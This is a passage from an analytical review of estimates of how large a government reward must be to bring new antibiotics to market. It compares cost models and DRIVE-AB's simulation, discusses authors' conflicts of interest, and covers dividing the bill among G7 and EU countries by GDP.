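Their more useful finding is that changing success rates by 10% affects the yearly payment considerably more than changing costs by 10%. In the O'Neill Review's base case, making a phase 2 trial 10% more expensive adds about $10 million to the break-even payment of $1.6 billion. Raising the phase 2 success rate by 10%, from 59.3% to 65.2%, cuts the payment by about $116 million, because the developer then needs fewer candidates in phase 2 and every earlier stage. A modeller who wants a more accurate reward should therefore spend more effort on measuring failure rates than trial costs.

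### Estimates made for governments

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which had worked on the GUARD reports, also raised its figure. In 2022 BCG reported that studies put the necessary reward between about $1 billion and $5 billion, and that large drug companies want a return of at least 10% to 12%. It proposed that governments pay $250 million a year for ten years for each type of drug they most need. Evans and colleagues cite BCG's cost estimate as $2 billion to $3 billion for the first antibiotic in a new class, but BCG did not disclose the inputs, so others cannot check it. BCG attributed Outterson's higher figure to higher costs and lower success rates. BCG assumed about 15 preclinical candidates per approved drug, compared with 36 projects in the Inserm report.

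BCG also suggested paying 75% of the full reward for the second drug in a class and 50% for the third. The cost models leave out the risk of coming second or third. A company that thinks it is equally likely to come first, second or third can expect 75% of the full reward on average, so the full reward would have to be a third larger to give it the same incentive as if it were sure to come first.

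PwC, another consulting firm, built a newer model for the European Commission's *Study on bringing AMR Medical Countermeasures to the Market* (2022). According to Inserm, PwC agreed that a reward of $3 billion to $4 billion was about right, but found that at that level only half of the preclinical projects that eventually succeed would be profitable. A reward sized for a typical project still leaves the costlier and slower ones losing money.

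To avoid this, PwC recommended prizes for drugs that reach certain stages before approval, and better coordination of the projects under way. The payments after approval might then need to total only $1 billion to $1.5 billion over ten years. The prizes would use up much of the saving, since some of them, like ERG's staged payments, would go to drugs that later fail. But a developer with an expensive project would receive some of the money when it needs it, and the government could stop paying for weak projects.

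More recent work has updated Outterson's estimate for inflation but kept his costs and success rates. Goh and colleagues used a price index for biomedical research to convert his $310 million a year, in 2019 dollars, to $363 million in 2024 dollars, with a range of $258 million to $562 million. The same adjustment would raise the $4.2 billion subscription to about $4.9 billion. Goh and colleagues note that a drug earning $363 million a year would rank only 230th among patented drugs worldwide. Outterson's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a US Senate subcommittee also uses the 2021 model.

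### Why some bodies quote $3.1 billion and others $4.2 billion

Both figures come from Outterson's model and are for a ten-year subscription that replaces sales income. The $4.2 billion subscription has to repay all the work from hit-to-lead onwards, while the $3.1 billion subscription has to repay a company that buys a phase 2-ready drug for $500 million and completes its development.

Outterson's summaries made his $3.1 billion and $4.2 billion estimates easy to confuse. In the newsletter and the presentation, he gave $3.1 billion as the best estimate for a subscription without adding that it applied to a drug bought after phase 1. BCG also used this figure, as did Goh and colleagues. Evans and colleagues described their $2.6 billion estimate as very close to Outterson's $3.1 billion, but theirs is for a drug starting preclinical work, so they should have compared it with $4.2 billion.

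Inserm's report presents $3.1 billion as the most practical estimate. Public and private funders already support much of the early research, and the report assumes that grants cover half the preclinical costs. Many small companies plan to sell their drug after phase 1. One possible buyer is the AMR Action Fund, which drug companies set up to pay for later trials.

Brassel and colleagues nonetheless chose $4.2 billion, arguing that a reward should support the whole pipeline, most of which has not reached phase 2. *An assessment of EU proposals for AMR incentives against Europe's fair share*, written for EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, also gives Outterson's figure as $4.2 billion. It lists $4.5 billion for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Inserm explains that this higher figure assumes the reward is the only source of development funding.

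The choice therefore depends on who pays for the early work. Inserm estimates that early projects need $560 million a year to produce six new drugs per decade, $370 million more than funders now provide. That is about $0.9 billion for each approved drug. Adding it to the $3.1 billion subscription gives $4.0 billion, close to the $4.2 billion that Outterson's model requires when the subscription covers everything. The comparison is rough, because funders would spend the $0.9 billion years before the subscription began, but it suggests that most of the difference between the two figures comes from how governments divide their spending between early funding and the subscription.

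A government will probably get too few drugs into phase 2 if it offers $3.1 billion without enough grants for early research, and it will pay for part of that research twice if it offers $4.2 billion and also funds the research directly.

The $500 million purchase price is another weak point in the lower figure. On the O'Neill Review's costs and success rates, a phase 2-ready drug would still have a 64% chance of failing, so even with a guaranteed $3.1 billion subscription it would be worth only about $380 million to a buyer that wanted a 10% return. The buyer could afford $500 million only if part of the price depended on later success, or if the drug's chances were better than the Review assumed. Otherwise, $3.1 billion would be too little.

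### The estimates on one basis

This table adds the newer estimates to the comparison of single payments on approval day, again assuming that yearly payments begin a year after approval. One column uses an 11% discount rate for every estimate, and the last uses each model's own rate, where known.

| Estimate | Headline total | When the developer is paid | Does it keep its sales income? | Value at approval, at 11% | Value at approval, at the model's rate |
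|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill Review (2016) | $0.8bn–$1.3bn | At approval | Yes | $0.8bn–$1.3bn | $0.8bn–$1.3bn (11%) |
| GUARD (2017) | $1.0bn | Over 8 years | Yes | $0.70bn | $0.75bn (9%) |
| DRIVE-AB (2018) | $1.0bn | Over 5 years | Yes | $0.74bn | – |
| Outterson, reward | $2.2bn | At approval | Yes | $2.2bn | $2.2bn (10%) |
| Outterson, subscription | $4.2bn | Over 10 years | No | $2.5bn | $2.6bn (10%) |
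| Outterson, subscription, phase 2-ready | $3.1bn | Over 10 years | No | $1.8bn | $1.9bn (10%) |
| BCG (2022) | $2.5bn | Over 10 years | No | $1.5bn | $1.4bn–$1.5bn (10%–12%) |
| European Commission (2022) | $3bn–$4bn | Over 10 years, assumed | – | $1.8bn–$2.4bn | – |
| Evans and colleagues (2024) | $2.6bn | Over 10 years | Yes, about $50m a year | $1.5bn | $1.5bn (11%) |

Evans and colleagues equate their ten payments with a single payment of $1.8 billion at launch. Discounting at 11% gives $1.5 billion if the first payment comes a year after launch and $1.7 billion if it comes on launch day, so their figure is slightly high.

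Even on this basis the later estimates are higher, at about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion for the three from 2016 to 2018. But the earlier estimates assume that the developer keeps its sales revenue as well as the reward. In the O'Neill Review's base case, a developer with no sales would need $1.5 billion at a 10% rate.

The next table traces the rise from a $1 billion reward, near the middle of the Review's range, to Outterson's $4.2 billion subscription, using these figures and a 10% discount rate throughout.

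| Change in the estimate | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of $1 billion at approval, on top of sales | – | $1.0bn |
| Less of the cost is left for sales to cover | $0.1bn | $1.1bn |
| Higher costs and risks | $1.1bn | $2.2bn |
| The payment replaces sales income | $0.4bn | $2.6bn |
| The developer waits up to ten years for the money | $1.6bn | $4.2bn |

The last two steps add $2.0 billion because of how the reward is paid, not because antibiotics are more expensive than the Review estimated. A government could avoid the $1.6 billion by paying everything on approval day, but it would then have less power to make the company keep supplying the drug. For a government that can borrow at much less than 10%, spreading the payments is worthwhile only if the extra control justifies the cost. At a borrowing rate of 3%, a promise of $420 million a year for ten years costs the government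 the equivalent of $3.6 billion on approval day, but is worth only $2.6 billion to the developer.

Differences in required returns explain less of the rise. Outterson uses 10% and the Review 11%, which should make his figure lower than the Review's. But within a single model the required return matters a great deal. Evans and colleagues show that raising it from 6% to 18% more than triples the yearly payment.

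The remaining $1.1 billion or so comes from disagreement between Outterson and the Review about costs and risk. Post-approval costs account for little of it. Replacing the Review's $146 million with $350 million over ten years, in line with Outterson's estimate of the cost of maintaining an antibiotic, adds only about $0.1 billion.

Longer development times probably account for more. Outterson's presentation cites a US Food and Drug Administration study in which the median antibacterial programme begun between 2000 and 2009 spent 8.2 years in clinical development. The Review allowed only 4.6 years for human trials and approval. Lengthening those stages to 8.2 years, with no other change, would raise its break-even payment by about $0.5 billion, because investors would wait longer for a return on the early work. If Outterson's model uses similar times, the remaining $0.5 billion would have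 to come from higher costs per project, including the overheads he thought earlier studies had left out.

Evans and colleagues' estimate is closer to the Review's. With $50 million a year in sales, their developer receives about $310 million a year at the peak, compared with $420 million in Outterson's subscription. But their estimate is not independent evidence for a lower figure, because they took medians from the published literature, including the Review's inputs, and left out the additional overheads.

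The best estimate for a drug starting from the laboratory is therefore probably a payment worth $1.5 billion to $2.6 billion on approval day, plus sales at the lower end. Narrowing this range requires better data on overheads, development times and early failures, most of which companies keep private.

### The authors' interests

Almost everyone who has estimated the reward has some connection to people who would benefit from a larger one. Drug industry associations commissioned the report by Brassel and colleagues and the EFPIA assessment. BCG prepared its report with the World Economic Forum, the Wellcome Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The EFPIA assessment cites a range of $2.1 billion to $4.5 billion from the BEAM Alliance, which represents small companies that develop antimicrobial drugs.

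Boston University paid for Outterson's study through its sabbatical programme. Pfizer gave him one of its internal eNPV models, though he says he made all the coding decisions himself. CARB-X, which he runs, is funded by six of the G7 governments, the European Commission and three foundations, and gives grants to companies that would become more valuable if governments promised larger rewards. These ties could lead him to choose pessimistic inputs. But he has mostly promoted $3.1 billion, the lower of his two subscription figures, and anyone who doubts his inputs can change them in the published model.

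A bigger problem is that the same few people appear in much of the literature. In his 2026 testimony, Outterson listed 13 major reports on antibiotic incentives. He had co-written three and had been an expert witness or interviewee for eight of the others. Evans and colleagues thanked him for comments on their draft, and he also co-wrote the paper by Goh and colleagues. John Rex, who publishes the newsletter, has advised several drug companies and owned shares in AstraZeneca, according to the disclosures in Outterson and Rex's *Global Pull Incentives for Better Antibacterials* (2023). Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same figure from separate data.

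Outterson told the senators that the required size of the payments was "well understood". His own estimates for a subscription covering the whole development process range from $3.3 billion to $8.9 billion. Participants at the 2024 Inserm symposium were less confident and called for an independent scientific panel to reconcile the models.

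## Simulations of how many developers a reward attracts

The cost models price one drug at a time. A government also needs to know how many drugs a given reward would bring, which depends on how many projects companies start, how many they abandon for lack of money and how many fail for other reasons. The European project DRIVE-AB simulated thousands of antibiotic projects and counted how many won approval at each size of reward. For vaccines, William Arnesen set a target, such as a 70% chance of at least one success, and calculated the prize that would attract enough attempts to reach it.

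### DRIVE-AB and its members

DRIVE-AB ran from October 2014 to December 2017. It had 16 public partners, most of them universities, and seven drug company partners: Astellas, AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck Sharp & Dohme, Pfizer, Roche and Sanofi. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, funded the project. Funding totaled €9.4 million, and the companies' in-kind support was equivalent to a third of that.

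The final report, *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline* (Årdal, Findlay and colleagues, 2018), recommended a market entry reward of $1 billion for each innovative antibiotic, paid in five yearly instalments on top of sales. Findlay worked for GlaxoSmithKline, and another of the eight authors, John Rex, took part for AstraZeneca. The companies also helped choose the simulation's inputs. For example, the modellers followed their suggestion to lower the highest yearly revenue a drug could earn to $800 million, which makes a reward look more necessary.

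### How the simulation works

A team based mainly at Uppsala University built the simulator, which *Simulating market entry rewards for antibiotics development* (Okhravi, Callegari and colleagues, 2018) also describes. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each project's costs, delays and luck at random and repeats the process, here 90,000 times. It covers 30 years in monthly steps. A project moves through the simulation as follows.

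1. The project enters preclinical work in the hands of a small company that can't afford to finish it.
2. The company looks for money. It takes any grant it qualifies for. Otherwise it tries one of three options at random: venture capital, a partnership with a large company or a sale to one. Large companies become available only after preclinical work.
3. If the company finds nothing, the project waits, and the wait lengthens after each failed attempt.
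4. Once there is money, everyone with a stake in the project values it together. If its eNPV is below their threshold, they drop it.
5. If they continue, the project passes or fails the stage at random, according to that stage's success rate. A project that passes returns to the search for money, unless a large company has already promised to pay for the rest.

The modellers took a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each stage's cost, duration and success rate from ERG's study. For a phase 3 trial, the success rate ranges from 31% to 79%, with 67% the most likely.

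The thresholds decide how many projects survive step 4. Venture capitalists accept any eNPV of zero or more, but they discount future income at 5% to 30% a year. Large companies discount at only 8% to 13%, but they require an eNPV of at least $50 million, $100 million, $200 million or $500 million, depending on the run. For the main results, the modellers kept only the more demanding investors, with thresholds of $200 million to $500 million for large companies and discount rates of 18% to 30% for venture capitalists. They also left out any drug expected to earn more than $1.5 billion in total, after production costs, because a reward made almost no difference to those drugs. They called this selection realistic, but also said it "makes the effect of pull and push incentives meaningful". The main results therefore show how a reward affects the projects that most need one.

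### What each size of reward produced

Without a reward, Årdal and colleagues expected about four innovative antibiotics in 30 years, with a range of two to eight. In their simulations, rewards between $0.8 billion and $1.5 billion produced 16 to 20, and the recommended $1 billion produced 18, with a range of 13 to 23. They called a drug innovative if existing resistance does not already weaken it, usually because it belongs to a new chemical class.

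The table gives their average counts for a reward paid on top of sales. The last two columns are calculated from the counts without grants and ignore discounting.

| Reward per drug | Innovative antibiotics in 30 years | With research grants as well | Total spent on rewards | Spending per extra antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 5.7 | – | – |
| $0.4bn | 6.0 | 7.9 | $2.4bn | $2.2bn |
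| $0.6bn | 11.1 | 11.8 | $6.7bn | $1.1bn |
| $0.8bn | 16.3 | 16.6 | $13.0bn | $1.1bn |
| $1.0bn | 16.5 | 18.4 | $16.5bn | $1.4bn |
| $1.25bn | 18.8 | 19.2 | $23.5bn | $1.7bn |
| $1.5bn | 19.4 | 20.0 | $29.1bn | $2.0bn |
| $3.0bn | 21.0 | 20.8 | $63.0bn | $3.9bn |

Most of the gain comes as the reward rises from $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion. Raising it further to $1.5 billion brings three more drugs for another $16 billion, or more than $5 billion each, because every developer receives the higher amount, including those who would have accepted less. Spending per extra antibiotic also exceeds the reward because the government pays for the five drugs that would have been developed without it.

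On these figures, a reward of $0.8 billion is better value than one of $1 billion, and the report's technical appendix also finds the largest gain at $0.8 billion. The $1 billion recommendation makes more sense if governments also increase grants. The report's headline figure of 18 drugs matches the column with grants, so the reward alone comes closer to tripling the number of drugs than to quadrupling it, which is the increase the report announced.

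Årdal and colleagues also simulated a broader reward that would pay for better versions of existing classes. A reward of $1 billion per drug raised the number of these approved over 30 years from about 15 to 52. Rewarding both these and the innovative drugs would cost about $68 billion, four times as much as rewarding the innovative drugs alone. They suggested smaller rewards for the improved versions and a limit on how many could qualify.

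### How far to trust the counts

Årdal and colleagues fixed the number of new projects in advance, at between 0.5 and 3 a month for innovative antibiotics, or about 630 over 30 years, so their simulation does not show a reward attracting new developers. The reward changes only how many of these projects their owners continue. If it also encouraged companies to start more projects, the simulation would understate its effect.

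In the simulation, innovative antibiotics are also no harder or more expensive to develop than ordinary ones. Approvals of each type are exactly proportional to the number of projects entering, so the types differ only in how often they arrive. A new class is usually harder to find and riskier to test, so it probably needs a larger reward than the simulated one.

At average success rates, about 5.3% of projects would win approval if companies dropped none for financial reasons. A project takes nearly 11 years, so those that start in the last third of the period can't finish in time, and the counts level off at about 21 drugs, the most that any reward could produce. Without a reward, the count is 4.9, so companies abandon about three-quarters of the antibiotics that would have worked.

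That share matters more than any other number in the exercise, and it is the hardest to check. The total of 4.9 is plausible, since DRIVE-AB counted only three antibiotics from the previous 20 years that would have qualified as innovative, a rate of 4.5 in 30 years. But the total could be about the same if fewer projects entered and companies abandoned only half of the workable drugs. About five drugs would then still reach the market without a reward, and no reward could produce more than ten.

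The formula printed in DRIVE-AB's report for how simulated investors value projects is also flawed. It multiplies every cash flow by the chance of reaching the project's last month, instead of by the chance of that cash flow occurring. An investor who used it would count a $20 million preclinical programme as costing about $1 million, and would almost ignore the money lost on failures.

The results suggest that the simulator did work this way. In the main scenario, the lowest discount rate for a venture capitalist is 18%. At that rate, a project with DRIVE-AB's average costs and success rates, a $1 billion reward and the highest sales allowed has expected income worth about $10 million at the start and expected costs worth about $22 million. Even at 10%, it would only roughly break even. Investors who calculated correctly would have turned down most of these projects, yet with a $1 billion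 reward the simulated investors went ahead with nearly 80% of those that could succeed.

If this reading is right, the true curve has a similar shape but rises at much higher rewards. It would also explain why DRIVE-AB arrived at a reward worth only about $0.75 billion on approval day, even though its investors want such high returns, while the reward in Outterson's model is $2.2 billion with a return to developers of just 10%.

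Two other doubts are smaller. Outterson thought DRIVE-AB's $10 million for post-approval costs was too low. Using Towse and colleagues' figure instead would take up almost $0.3 billion of the five instalments and cut the number of drugs from 16.5 to about 14. The sales forecasts were also generous, since the scenario includes drugs that reach $270 million a year. But that error can't be large, because in the simulation a reward that replaces sales entirely has to be only $0.25 billion higher to produce the same number of drugs.

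### Grants and rewards

In the simulation, grants covering more than 40% of the cost of research up to phase 2 raise the share of projects that win approval only from 0.76% to 0.94%, while a $0.6 billion reward raises it to 1.76%. Okhravi and colleagues concluded that increasing revenue may be more efficient than reducing costs.

The modellers also compared the public cost of different ways to raise approvals by at least half. A government could promise a $0.8 billion reward that replaces sales, which would cost it $10.9 million for each project entering preclinical work. A $0.6 billion reward combined with grants covering 80% of early research would cost $38.1 million per project, because most of the grant money goes to projects that fail.

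This comparison is less favourable to rewards than it looks, because an investor who ignores the cost of failures places little value on a grant that covers it. The comparison also leaves out the grants that universities use to discover new compounds, which would bring in more projects.

Two later studies are more favourable to public funding of research. *Economics of Public Antibiotics Development* (Okhravi, 2020) simulated the development of drugs for six kinds of infection to compare rewards with a government that pays for development itself. It found that direct funding could be cheaper for future antibiotics, even if the government ran projects less efficiently than a company, because companies need a return for the long wait before a reward. Rewards might still be necessary for drugs already in development.

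Majewska estimated a model from what antibiotic companies did, instead of assuming how they decide. An extra $1 million in push funding raised the chance that a firm's projects succeeded in clinical trials by 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that lack of money was holding the firms back. Majewska also estimated that a pull incentive that began in 2012 made eligible projects 21 percentage points more likely to succeed than similar projects from before that year.

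DRIVE-AB recommended both grants and rewards. It put existing grants for antibiotic research at about $550 million a year and asked for $250 million more, an increase of nearly half. The $250 million estimate came from interviews with companies and a review of current projects, and the simulation did not test it. Companies that received a reward would pay back any grants for their clinical trials. Årdal and colleagues expected rewards for two drugs by 2021, which would bring the cost of the whole programme to $1.2 billion a year.

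### Disagreement inside the project

The report's members did not all agree on its recommendations. They disagreed mainly over partial delinkage, which some argued would encourage companies to oversell the drug. Årdal and colleagues accepted this risk and said it would need close monitoring. They preferred partial delinkage because it fits existing insurance systems and is easier to try out.

Some members wanted to go further and ban companies from promoting a rewarded antibiotic, with a few exceptions. Others wanted a new international body to own the patents on every rewarded drug and organise its manufacture and distribution. Årdal and colleagues rejected that plan as more expensive and doubted that governments would give the body so much money. People consulted outside the project also disagreed, with some thinking $1 billion was too high and others too low.

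ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, had joined the project through Uppsala University. It left in May 2017, citing conflicts of interest and the way the project was run. Årdal and colleagues wrote that they lost an important voice for civil society when it left, and admitted that they could have set up a more formal way of reaching agreement earlier.

### A prize large enough for one success

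A government may care more about the chance of getting at least one drug than about the average number of drugs. *A methodology to estimate the size of an advance market commitment* (Arnesen, 2025) derives the size of the payment from that chance.

Arnesen builds on a 2022 model by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. In that model, if a product is nearly ready, the research money is already spent and the commitment only has to persuade companies to build enough factory capacity, as with the 2009 commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. If the product is a long way off, the commitment has to pay for research as well. The model assumes a single company whose research always succeeds, while Arnesen allows for failure and several competitors.

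Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of success, independent of the others, and that n companies make one attempt each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the target, θ, gives the number of attempts needed:

n = ln(1 − θ) / ln(1 − p)

The successful companies share a single prize, X. The funder pays it with probability θ, so the companies together expect θX, and each expects θX / n. A company makes an attempt only if this covers its expected cost, E[c]. The smallest prize that works is therefore

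X = n × E[c] / θ = E[c] × ln(1 − θ) / (θ × ln(1 − p))

With p at 3%, θ at 70% and a cost of $1.8 million per attempt, n is about 40 and X is about $102 million. Both X and E[c] are values when research starts, so the funder eventually has to pay more than X.

The prize needed rises faster than the target chance of success, because each additional company adds less to that chance and is more likely to have to share the prize. A 90% target would need 76 attempts and a $151 million prize.

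#### Few companies

Most industries do not have 40 companies able to make a credible attempt. If one company makes all 40, it gains nothing from a second success, so it values its last attempt only for the case in which the other 39 fail. The prize then has to satisfy

X = E[c] × (1 − p) / (p × (1 − θ))

which comes to $194 million in the same example, nearly double. The premium shrinks quickly as companies join. It takes about $137 million with two companies, $117 million with four and $111 million with six.

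#### Attempts that fail together

Independent attempts would make success almost certain if there were enough of them, which is unrealistic. The product may be impossible with current science, or a company may base all its attempts on the same mistaken idea. Arnesen adds a chance η that the product is possible at all and a chance γ that a given company's approach can work. With k companies making m attempts each, the chance of at least one success becomes

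θ = η × (1 − [1 − γ × (1 − (1 − p)^m)]^k)

where p is now the success rate of an attempt whose approach can work. No prize can raise θ above η. As the target approaches that limit, the number of attempts rises very steeply, and so does the prize.

### The cattle vaccine

Arnesen applies the model to a vaccine that would reduce the methane that cattle produce in digestion. Ranchers would not pay for the vaccine because they gain nothing from it, so the commitment has to supply all of the developer's income. The funder would pay $10.33 for each of about 92 million doses over ten years, $953 million in total. That is worth $702 million today at the 2% annual discount rate Arnesen uses for the funder.

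This is seven times the $102 million from the simple formula. Part of the difference comes from the inputs. Arnesen's success rate is 2.67%. The paper gives the target as 70% in one place and two-thirds in another, but its results fit two-thirds. With these inputs, the simple formula gives $110 million. The table adds the other features of the case one at a time.

| Feature added | Size of commitment, in today's value |
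|---|---|
| Simple formula with Arnesen's inputs | $110m |
| Six companies make all the attempts | $119m |
| Attempts can fail together | $244m |
| Companies wait more than 15 years, on average, for the money | $588m |
| Companies must also make the doses, at $2.25 each | $741m |

This reconstruction ends about 5% above Arnesen's figure, which small differences in timing could explain.

The largest increase comes from the delay before the company is paid. The vaccine takes eight years to develop, and ranchers adopt it slowly over the next ten. A dollar paid 15 years after research starts is worth about 31 cents to a company that discounts at 8.05%, but it costs the funder 74 cents at a discount rate of 2%. So the funder gives up about $2.40 for each dollar of value that reaches the company.

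The commitment has to be twice as large if attempts can fail for the same reason. Arnesen puts the chance that the vaccine is possible at 75% and the chance that a given company's approach can work at two-thirds. The number of attempts needed then rises from 41 to 67, and each attempt is worth less to the company that makes it.

The effects of competition and shared failure reinforce each other. With three companies instead of six, the commitment would rise from $702 million to $1,281 million. If the target were a 50% chance of success, well below the 75% limit, the same change would add only 19%. The lower target is also much cheaper, at $447 million.

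If two companies succeed under a subsidy per dose, they also compete on price and pass part of the subsidy on to buyers, so a company that expects a rival will expect to keep less of it. Arnesen estimates that this adds 10% to 20% to the size of the commitment. A fixed reward on approval avoids the problem.

The $702 million figure is rough. Arnesen's costs and success rates come from a study of a poultry vaccine, and the number of companies and the two chances of shared failure are judgments informed by interviews. If the success rate were 1% instead of 2.67%, the commitment would have to be $1.66 billion, and at 5% it would be $437 million. The formulas are most useful for finding which of these estimates matter most.

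Arnesen also finds that a pull incentive can cost three to four times as much as paying for the same attempts directly, in line with Okhravi's result for antibiotics. The argument for paying more is that companies know better than the funder which of them are likely to succeed, and that a company paid only for doses given to cattle has a reason to make a vaccine that ranchers will use.

### One prize or a reward for every drug

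Most antibiotic proposals, including DRIVE-AB's, promise the full reward to every drug that qualifies. The formula for n applies whether or not a proposal does this, because it depends only on the success rate.

At the O'Neill Review's success rates, 49 candidates have only a 64% chance of producing at least one drug. A 90% chance requires about 112 candidates, which would produce 2.3 drugs on average.

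To get the 90% chance, a government could offer a single prize for the successful companies to share. With the Review's costs, the prize would have to be about $3.7 billion on approval day, not counting costs after approval. If the government instead paid for every drug, it would have to offer $1.47 billion for each. The expected bill is about $3.4 billion either way, because it has to cover the expected cost of 112 attempts.

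The single prize limits what the government can owe. If the government pays for every drug, there is a one in five chance that four or more will succeed, bringing the bill to at least $5.9 billion. But when every successful drug earns the full reward, a company does not have to guess how many rivals will succeed, and a second success is worth as much to it as the first. Paying for every drug therefore requires no premium when there are few companies, which matters in a field that most large companies have left.

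Arnesen's formula also gives a second success no public value. That may be fair for a cattle vaccine, but it is wrong for antibiotics, because a second drug is useful when bacteria become resistant to the first. Årdal and colleagues also note that the first drug in a class is not always the best. BCG's proposal to pay less for the second and third drugs in a class is a compromise between the two schemes.

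A reward for every drug still doesn't guarantee that companies will start 112 projects. DRIVE-AB assumed about 21 innovative antibiotic projects a year, and at that rate it would take more than five years to reach 112. The projects could also all fail for the same reason. If there were a one in five chance that none of the current approaches could produce a new class of antibiotic, the chance of getting one would stay below 80% however many projects companies started and however large the reward.

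## Reports for the G7 and the division of the bill

Most of the estimates so far are worldwide totals, and several countries would have to share the bill. The usual proposal is that the G7 should pay, alone or with the rest of the European Union. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### What the ministers commissioned

The G7 finance ministers (2021) promised further steps to fix the antibiotic market in a statement on 13 December 2021. They listed pull incentives and pilot schemes as possibilities to explore, but set no amount and no deadline. They also asked two bodies for a progress update in 2022. One was WHO, and the other was the Global AMR R&D Hub, a partnership of governments and donors launched in 2018 at the request of G20 members. (AMR stands for antimicrobial resistance.)

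The Hub and WHO delivered the update in May 2022 and wrote two more, in 2023 and 2024. The finance ministers had not asked them to work out the size of a reward, which the German health ministry's consultants had done for GUARD. The Global AMR R&D Hub and WHO's *Incentivising the development of new antibacterial treatments* (2024) mostly tracks what each G7 country has done and how much funders have spent on research. It adopts Outterson's 2021 estimates, which it gives as about $220 million to $480 million a year per drug for ten years.

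That range matches Outterson's estimates for a company that buys a phase 2-ready drug. His estimates for a drug starting in the laboratory are higher. The Global AMR R&D Hub and WHO do not mention that the range assumes a phase 2-ready drug, so a minister could easily take $480 million as the most a drug would need from start to finish. They say separately that grants for antibiotic research need to rise by $250 million to $400 million a year, which would pay for some of the early work.

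### Dividing a total by GDP

The usual way to divide a global reward is by the size of each country's economy. A country's fair share is

payment = R × GDP of the country / combined GDP of all the paying countries

where R is the yearly amount that the developer needs from all of them together.

Brassel and colleagues calculated the United Kingdom's share of Outterson's subscription of $420 million a year for ten years, or $4.2 billion in total. The UK has about 7.1% of the G7's GDP, so if only the G7 paid, it would owe about $30 million (£23 million) a year for each drug. If the whole G20 and the remaining EU countries paid, the UK's share would fall to 3.8%, or about £12 million a year. The United States would save the most, and its ten-year bill would fall from $2.3 billion to $1.19 billion.

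Brassel and colleagues think it very unlikely that the whole G20 will pay. Nine of its members are middle-income countries, and two had no national plan against resistance. They consider £23 million the more realistic figure for the UK.

Goh and colleagues chose a group between these two, the G7 plus all 27 EU countries. The United States has 40.6% of this group's GDP, the EU 40.4%, Japan 9.3%, the UK 6.0% and Canada 3.7%. The table shows how much the UK would pay per drug each year, in 2019 dollars, for each group and each of Outterson's two subscription totals.

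| Who pays | UK share of GDP | UK payment, $3.1bn total | UK payment, $4.2bn total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7.1% | $22m | $30m |
| G7 and EU | 6.0% | $19m | $25m |
| G20 and EU | 3.8% | $12m | $16m |

The UK's bill depends more on who else pays than on which total is right. Using the smaller total instead of the larger one cuts the UK's payment by about a quarter, while splitting the bill among the G20 and EU instead of the G7 cuts it by almost half.

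Under a *revenue guarantee*, a government pays only the difference between its share and what the drug earns from sales in that country. A country that owed $22 million and bought $8 million of the drug would add $14 million. Goh and colleagues treat the share as a minimum, so the company keeps any sales income above it. Under their proposal, a country would pay nothing for any year in which its patients could not get the drug.

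Fair shares are also averages across drugs. Goh and colleagues would pay more than the share for drugs with large clinical benefits and less for the others. The UK's scheme now pays up to £23.7 million a year, almost exactly the UK's share if only the G7 pays. The lowest of the scheme's four bands pays about a quarter as much, so the average payment will be lower than that share. Contracts can last up to 16 years, though, which may make up some of the difference.

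### The Canadian panel and the drug industry

Canada's public health agency asked an expert panel which pull incentives would bring more new antibiotics to Canadian patients. The panel's report, the Council of Canadian Academies' *Overcoming Resistance* (2023), put the global cost at $2 billion to $4 billion per drug and said this might be more than any one country could afford. It recommended a subscription, with the federal government topping up what provinces and territories pay for the drug.

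The panel calculated that Canada's fair share per drug would average C$14.5 million a year for ten years if the G7 and EU paid, or C$18 million if only the G7 did. The smaller payment is about US$11 million a year. Since Canada has 3.7% of the combined GDP of the G7 and EU, that implies a global total of about $3 billion per drug over ten years. The panel expected no more than two or three new drugs to qualify in a decade, though some existing ones might qualify at the start. Three contracts at once would cost Canada about C$44 million a year at the lower rate.

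Kevin Outterson, John Rex and Christine Årdal, who led the DRIVE-AB report, all sat on the panel, and Adrian Towse reviewed a draft. The panel's range therefore does not independently support the earlier estimates. When Outterson and Rex endorsed the Canadian figures in their newsletter, AMR.Solutions (2023), they noted that they had served on the panel.

IFPMA, the international association of drug manufacturers, asked for more in *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline by implementing new R&D pull incentives* (September 2025). It wants $4.2 billion per drug in 2019 dollars, split among the G7 and the EU in proportion to GDP, with full schemes in place by 2029. At that total, Canada would pay about C$20 million a year instead of C$14.5 million. The association accepts any kind of pull incentive, as long as the total is large enough.

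The $4.2 billion is the best estimate of a single model, but IFPMA, whose members would receive the money, describes it as the result of years of research by experts who built on one another's work.

### When some countries do not pay

A formula for dividing the bill does not ensure that governments pay their shares. A new antibiotic benefits every country where doctors can use it, including those that paid nothing towards its development, so each government has a reason to *free ride* by leaving the cost to the others.

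The table shows what happens to a $420 million yearly subscription if some of the G7 and EU countries stay out. The third column gives the value of the payments on approval day, discounted at 10%. The last column shows what the UK would have to pay if the remaining countries made up the shortfall.

| Who pays | Developer receives each year | Value at approval | UK payment if the payers cover the gap |
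|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and EU | $420m | $2.6bn | $25m |
| All except Japan and Canada | $365m | $2.2bn | $29m |
| All except the United States | $249m | $1.5bn | $42m |
| EU and UK only | $195m | $1.2bn | $54m |
| UK only | $25m | $0.2bn | $420m |

The developer could still sell the drug in countries that stayed out, but those sales would replace little of the lost income. The US share of the subscription is $171 million a year, more than ten times the sales of the median new antibiotic.

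Losing part of the reward can also reduce the number of new drugs by a larger proportion. In DRIVE-AB's simulation, halving a reward of $0.8 billion removed about nine-tenths of its effect. A country that pays its share while others do not may therefore get almost no new drugs for its money. It would pay less than planned if few drugs reached the market, but companies already selling an eligible drug would still be paid.

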